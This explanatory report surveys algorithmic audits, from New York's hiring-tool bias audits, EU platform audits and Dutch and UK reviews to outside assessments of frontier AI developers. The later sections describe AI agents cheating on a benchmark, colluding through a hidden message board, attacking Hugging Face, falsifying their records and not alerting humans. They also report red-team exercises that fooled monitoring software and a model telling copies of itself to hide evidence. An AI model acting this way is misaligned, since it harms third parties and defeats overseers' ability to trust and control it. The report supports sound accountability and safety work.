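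Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. At $1,500 a day, a continuing violation of the city's law costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assembled a larger collection of 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors to find them. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

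In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not conflict with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386. The 13 reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and randomly scattered, about half the reports of that length will contain at least one. All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so comparing only men and women would have missed them.

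### What the published ratios leave out

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor had to leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 45% of the most successful group, and another 50 applicants did not give their race. The published ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 0.89. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 in 150 and the ratio 0.59. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.33.

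Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

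Some auditors used invented "test data" instead of data on real applicants. The city's rules allow this when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit could show how the tool treats real applicants.

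Readers can also learn little about a particular employer from an audit based on real applicants. Auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. They suspected that four companies using tools from the vendor HireVue had published results from the same analysis. Employers can also leave out data from certain periods, as long as they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

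The audits can't yet show whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Several employers or auditors had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, leaving the old report available only to people who had saved a copy.

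### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the New York City department that enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered the two years to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures and complaint records, and posed as members of the public with a complaint.

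Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the low number it received was poor evidence that employers were complying.

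The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison did not cover employers that had published nothing.

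The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, since its staff had missed nearly all the potential violations in the audits they read.

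Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. These changes suggest that the department can enforce the law better than before, but they don't show that any employer has paid a penalty for a missing or defective bias audit.

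The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

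### Accounting and consulting firms on the largest platforms

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act can examine a company in much more depth than a New York bias auditor because they have wider legal access. They check each duty in the Act separately and then give an overall opinion. The table combines the overall opinions reported in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* with the 2026 edition of KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, which compares the conclusions of the two audit rounds.

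| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines due for audit | 19 | 23 |
| Reports published by early December | 19 | 21 |
| Reports with at least one negative conclusion | 18 | 19 |
| Reports with none | Wikipedia | Snapchat, Stripchat |
| Conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions that were positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions that were negative | 11% | 6% |

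Auditors found that almost every platform met most of its duties but still failed overall, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that published one transparency report late could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored illegal content. Stripchat, an adult video site, received the only fully positive opinion in 2025, but this does not mean it was the safest platform in Europe.

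A negative conclusion on one duty can describe a fault that has since been fixed. Google (2025) published an audit of its app store, Google Play, for the year to 31 May 2025. The auditor, Ernst & Young, separated duties the company had not met from those it had partly met, and marked the partial failures that the company had already corrected or was correcting under its response to an earlier audit. It counted all of these as negative conclusions. Readers have to check the description of the individual test to see how serious a fault was.

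The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is the best sign so far that platforms respond to these audits. Each year's auditor can check whether a platform did what it promised after the previous audit. But the fall could have other causes. Four platforms joined in the second round, some companies changed auditors, and auditors may have become more lenient as they learned the work. The three percentages also add up to 100 in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor gave no conclusion on a duty that had received a negative one the year before, the negative share would fall even if the company had not improved.

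Auditors most often found fault with how platforms handle content day to day. Content moderation received the most negative conclusions in the second round, and KPMG lists the duties on terms and conditions, user reporting of illegal content, and transparency reports as continuing problems. These duties have fairly definite steps that an auditor can test. For example, an auditor can submit a report of illegal content and check whether the platform acknowledges it.

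Regulators, by contrast, have focused on platforms' duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's health. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment but will find it much harder to judge whether the platform identified the right risks. The platform may even have set the standard it is judged by. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlights reports that disclose "platform-defined" benchmarks for compliance. Disclosing these benchmarks at least lets outsiders see how demanding they were.

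### Auditors and the European Commission on the same duties

Auditors sometimes issue a disclaimer instead of a conclusion on a duty. In the first round of audits, every report contained a disclaimer, a negative conclusion or a positive one with comments, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2025). In the second, KPMG found that the European Commission's open investigations still constrained the overall conclusions. This caution is understandable, because the Commission may have evidence that the auditor lacks and may soon contradict the report. But a disclaimer for this reason leaves readers without an independent opinion on the duties where the regulator most doubts compliance.

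In the first round of DSA audits, the consulting firm FTI gave X, formerly Twitter, unfavourable conclusions on some duties that the Commission was then investigating, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, as platforms were releasing that year's risk reports, which Bernard (2025) covers in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. The Commission objected to the way X sold "verified" status, the poor quality of its advertising archive, and the obstacles it created for researchers seeking public data.

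This supports FTI's judgement, but it doesn't show that the audit uncovered anything new. FTI already knew which matters to examine, because the Commission had announced preliminary findings against X on the same three in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. DSA Observatory regards this as a way of avoiding the first auditor's recommendations. The change alone doesn't prove that motive, and BDO's overall opinion was also negative. The second audit, published by X (2025), covers a little over ten months, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. A new auditor has to learn the company's systems in that time and may not know which of last year's explanations were false.

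In October 2025 the Commission also reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content. The companies can still contest these findings. Auditors across the industry had often faulted platforms' compliance with the same reporting duty. This overlap suggests that the auditors were testing something that matters to users, but it doesn't establish that Meta's own auditor had found the faults the Commission described.

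Researchers have only begun to assess the quality of these audits. Solarova and Pecher (2026) noted that little is known about how auditors work or whether the audits make platforms comply. They compared selected reports on three duties that concern algorithms: not profiling children for advertising, explaining recommendations, and not using sensitive data to target advertisements. Because every auditor covers the same legal duties, outsiders can at least compare platforms on one duty at a time. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* does this for the rule that platforms must let influencers label paid posts.

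### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The government had no common set of such requirements, so the Court drew one up in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. It then used a risk analysis to choose which algorithms to examine (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022).

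| Organisation | Purpose of the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Match traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Check that benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
| Police | Predict where and when crime is likely | No check for bias |
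| Migration directorate | Check whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with the contractor on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assess the quality of passport photographs | Could not verify that the algorithm worked correctly |
| Enterprise agency | Award pandemic support to businesses | Weak general IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
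| Social insurance bank | Assess state pension applications | Weak general IT controls |

Many of these faults were ordinary management failures that someone who could only query the algorithm would not have found. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an employee could have altered the data behind a pension decision without being identified. The passport case is more technical. Software that judges photographs can reject people of some skin colours more often than others, and the office, which had outsourced the work, had no means of its own to check whether this was happening.

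The three systems that met the Court's requirements included one that helps decide whether people may drive. Their success is evidence that working systems can satisfy the framework, even when their use has serious consequences.

The responsible minister promised immediate action, but the Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". A public audit office can publish its findings and report to parliament, but it can't make an agency change its software. The Court also warned against assuming that it is safe to stop using an algorithm. When the social insurance bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

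The Court chose the nine algorithms because they seemed risky, so its findings do not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were defective. Two years later it asked 70 government organisations about all their AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations listed 433 systems, of which 167 were still experiments. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court also noted that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

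The two Dutch reviews complement each other. In the first, auditors tested a few systems closely enough to find out whether they were under control. In the second, they counted how many systems existed but relied on what the organisations told them, so the count would miss any AI that an organisation didn't know it was using.

Other public auditors have met the same obstacle. In 2026, state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of algorithmic tools. The list may have grown because agencies are reporting more honestly or because they are using more AI, and only an independent search could show which.

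A local auditor's warning may not lead to a wider investigation. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit warned that the city might be using sex and neighbourhood to calculate residents' risk of welfare fraud. A member of parliament asked the national government to look into such algorithms. According to Compact, the minister declined to commission a central investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own algorithms.

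### The UK regulator's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited several companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The companies agreed to be audited. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*, the auditors issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes.

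Unlike most New York bias audits, these audits examined how the tools handled information as well as whom they selected. Some tools guessed an applicant's sex or ethnicity from their name, as BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) describes, and some let recruiters filter applicants by protected characteristics. Other companies had not properly tested their tools' accuracy or had collected more personal data than they needed. If a recruiter filters out an entire group, the tool's selection rates may not show it, because those applicants never receive a score, but an auditor who examines the tool's features can see the filter.

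Bias auditors need to know applicants' race and sex to compare selection rates, but many applicants in New York had not provided this information. Auditors could fill the gaps by guessing from names, but the guesses will sometimes be wrong, and the ICO treated such inference as an example of unfair processing. Asking applicants for the information and explaining why it is needed is slower but gives the auditor better data.

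The companies the ICO audited accepted or partly accepted all its recommendations (ICO, 2024). The Dutch Court of Audit got a much worse response from the police, though the two cases aren't comparable. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing to change than those that refuse, and a company may have "partly accepted" a recommendation while rejecting most of it. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* reports that the ICO left out tools that process biometric data and those that use generative AI, so its findings don't cover software that analyses a candidate's face in a video interview or a chatbot that summarises CVs.

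### What independent researchers found first

Academic researchers had shown what outsiders could find before any of these audits took place. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, to which they had only black-box access. They classified 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries by skin tone and sent them to each company's public service. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure for all the photographs would have hidden most of this difference.

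Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had seen the results and the press had reported them. They also tested two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
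| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved substantially by the second, when Amazon and Kairos were tested for the first time and had higher error rates than any of them. This is some of the best available evidence that an audit can change a product. It would be stronger if the first audit had included Amazon and Kairos, because those two might have started with worse systems and been improving at the same pace. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect in a second test. And a more accurate system isn't necessarily less harmful, since police can use accurate face analysis to follow people who have done nothing wrong.

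In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The study would have been impossible without internal records from one large hospital, which covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients and included each patient's risk score, diagnoses, test results and costs. Among patients whose score was just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

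The disparity arose because the algorithm used predicted medical costs as a substitute for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who tested only their accuracy would have passed it. Auditors needed health records to see that the algorithm was directing care away from people who needed it.

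The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients referred automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a version that predicted both health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. This test used stored records, so finding out whether patients became healthier would have required following them after hospitals adopted the new version.

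### From findings to fewer harms

The number of problems an auditor reports depends on how thoroughly the auditor looks. New York's enforcement department and the State Comptroller reviewed the audits of the same 32 companies, and the department reported one problem while the Comptroller reported 17. If the department's reviewers improve, the number of recorded violations will rise even if employers behave better. A lower number could likewise reflect either better behavior or less thorough auditing, so the drop in negative conclusions about online platforms needs support from another measure, such as how quickly platforms remove illegal posts after someone reports them.

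Published audits can also mislead readers about systems with no published audit. Suppose 100 employers commission a bias audit, and half the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only five of the 50 with bad results do, the public will see 45 audits. Only 11% of those will show a low ratio, although the true share is 50%. These figures are invented, but the interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection occurs. Selection can also make systems look worse than they are. The Dutch Court deliberately chose risky algorithms, and researchers are more likely to write about a striking failure than about a tool that passed.

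Few of these studies included a comparison group. A city could test whether bias audits reduce discrimination by requiring them immediately for a randomly chosen half of the employers that use a certain kind of tool, and a year later for the rest. Researchers would compare how the two groups treated applicants during that year. They would also have to include decisions by human recruiters, because an employer might respond to the audit by switching off the tool.

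Such a trial would need hiring records from the employers that had not yet been audited, and New York's law gives nobody a right to see those records.

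## What outside assessments of frontier AI developers have found

Outside assessors of frontier developers have mostly worked by invitation, on terms negotiated with the company. The fullest public account of such terms comes from METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, which investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

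### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

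About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, according to METR. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached the platform until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

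### Seven questions and a fixed set of dates

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood would spend two days at OpenAI's offices and answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
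- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym tests contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair question, and METR found that the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating. But a company in OpenAI's position would want it asked, because blaming cheating on the test's design is less embarrassing than blaming it on the model.

OpenAI also set the dates of the agreed period, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators' records supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their scope. They saw only one transcript (the record of a single agent's reasoning and actions) from before 7 July, so nearly all the evidence came from the last seven of the 18 days.

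The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request records, but they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not run the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test how it would behave in a different situation, such as one where it could easily report the message board to a human.

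METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI used this right to limit the public version to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the removed quotations and marked the paraphrases.

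### What the extra visits added

The two planned days became six because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Write a partial account without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and message board, with more time | Decode shared files, estimate when each action took place, and measure how much was missing |
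| 15–16 August | Another 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Reconstruct the main events, see who wrote and read each message, and discover falsified records |

Between the first two visits, METR proposed a much broader set of records but offered to go ahead without them if it could describe the gap in its report. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the records would take a lot of time.

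On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could match only three of those 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. This result gave both sides a good reason to fill the gap, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to examine a more complete set.

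OpenAI also changed how it selected the transcripts. It had selected the earlier ones by searching for signs of the intrusion, which helps to reconstruct a break-in but is a poor way to estimate what share of agents took part. For the third visit, it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. An outsider can understand that rule and check whether it leaves anything out.

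The last visit also changed the findings. An earlier search for deception had missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96, or about 7%. If the work had ended on schedule, their answer about concealment would have omitted this falsification, one of the most important facts.

### Tracing 100 messages

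The investigators repeated the completeness test, which accountants call tracing, on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. They again drew 100 messages at random, this time from those sent between 7 and 13 July, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a stretch of activity. It could not identify who wrote the remaining message.

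METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100 random tests, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, so the sample is just large enough to support a figure above 95%. METR estimated that the transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%. With seven failures in 100, the true figure could be as low as about 87%, although a separate estimate of the activity lost in one common way was only 3% or 4%.

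This test can't reveal agents that never used the main board. The investigators found some agents that had communicated elsewhere, but believed those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones. OpenAI also supplied both of the records that the test compared. Agents had gained administrator access to the system running the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents could have deleted or edited messages before then. METR could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because the agents it saw trying to delete messages never succeeded.

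### What the investigators established

The evidence of the agents' behavior that week is strong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

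The agents' collaboration went beyond exchanging tips. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat.

The conclusions about concealment are less certain. The falsified entries investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the entries were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But a skilful falsification would be hard to see in a transcript. METR argued that if agents had falsified records without leaving a trace, it would have expected to find some partly successful attempts too. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on investigators being able to recognise such attempts.

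The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

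More subtly, the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

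METR did not see any analysis agent lie, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. It thought the work could not have been done in the available time without AI. It would have been useful to have another developer's model reread a random sample, because that model would be less likely to have the same bias.

### What the terms excluded

The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

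These exclusions covered much of what the public might want to know, including whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests it paused in July. On 4 July, agents used the software store so heavily that it failed. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and paused some of its tests. It replaced the store with a clean copy on 6 July and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were exchanging messages again. METR could report this sequence, largely from what OpenAI told it.

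OpenAI said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. More evidence appeared after the report. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. METR's answers to its seven questions could all be correct and still lead readers to underestimate the problem.

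OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, does not fill this gap. It acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis, and METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Where the two reports agree, they may be drawing on the same evidence. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of METR's work.

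### A precedent, or access on the company's terms

METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's cooperation set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI gave outside investigators access while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more when the investigators found gaps. The findings reflected very poorly on OpenAI's models, and the investigators described the weaknesses of their own work at length.

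Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash, and bring in experts such as METR. To protect developers, the body would open investigations only after defined events and limit them to the incident.

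METR's own account partly supports the critics. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Concern for those relationships affected its editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Readers can check some of those conclusions against the published evidence, but they cannot know which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

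The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about how well OpenAI managed them. People can easily overlook this distinction when a company cites an independent report. When US congressman Casar asked OpenAI about several security incidents, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood assessment, among other documents. He called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted.

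### METR's proposal for fuller investigations

METR published a proposal for much more thorough investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or review them closely.

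A full investigation would cover what happened and why. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the planned repairs would deal with its causes. To find out, they would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would also train a model without parts of that data to see whether it still misbehaved.

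At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and nearly complete transcripts for one week, but not the main model or the training data. They had six days, while METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The proposal allows for narrower first investigations that give the public basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. A fuller investigation could still follow, because an encrypted model still exists and the company could later let investigators run it under strict controls.

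Even with better terms, investigators may find future incidents harder to reconstruct. They learned why agents joined the attack by reading the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after METR published its report. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable", and safety researchers warned that technical changes could make this kind of investigation harder.

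### A risk assessment across four companies

Before the incident, METR had assessed the risk of agents acting without permission at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR negotiated agreements for the project and prepared a private report for each company, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information on how the companies used and monitored them.

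The main question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

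To reach these conclusions, METR ran benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, such as trying to hack METR's own systems, and collected 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

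In a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) lists the weaknesses the researcher found, including overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that nobody monitored. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, while an AI agent would have had to do much of that planning in reasoning the company could read. Monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

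The finding that monitors can read an agent's plans was as important as the flaws in the monitoring software. METR based this finding partly on the companies' own statements, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models to make their reasoning look readable, and partly on tests of how well models performed without written reasoning.

The Hugging Face incident began seven weeks after METR published the report. Hundreds of agents pursued an attack that nobody had authorised, and OpenAI took a week to realise it. This makes METR's warning look well founded, although the incident differed somewhat from the event METR had described, because people at OpenAI had launched the agents for a test. The incident is also roughly consistent with the limits METR described, since investigators could reconstruct most of the agents' activity once they looked for it.

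The assessment was not tied to a product launch. METR sees this as an advantage because a company may use a model internally long before the public can, and because an assessor can repeat a company-wide review at regular intervals. But a review that is not tied to a decision gives the company no deadline for fixing what the assessor finds.

### A pre-release test without a usable score

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a version with fewer safeguards, the model's unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

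The model cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable figure, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts. In some tasks the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

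| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Because the part of the evaluation that METR controlled gave no clear answer, its conclusion on risk depended more heavily on the company's evidence.

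OpenAI released the model to selected partners on 26 June, according to R&D World, the same day that METR published its summary. The release shows that a developer can launch a model even when the outside evaluator has been unable to measure the ability it set out to test. It isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning, because METR had found no reason in its own assessment to oppose a release.

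METR had also noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to see, because worse ones would probably also have been noticed. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying if training had only taught it to avoid detection. Less than two weeks later, agents running on the same model were among those that cheated together on ExploitGym. METR had correctly identified the tendency, but its software tasks did not test what more than a thousand agents would do with a shared message board.

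METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check for confidential information, not review the conclusions, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

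### Testing the monitoring at OpenAI

In October 2026, METR published the results of an exercise at OpenAI similar to the one at Anthropic. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

This exercise tested a safeguard directly, which was part of what the Hugging Face investigators had agreed to leave out. It could not show whether that safeguard would have caught the agents in July, because OpenAI had changed its monitoring after the incident.

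## Who the auditors are and who pays them

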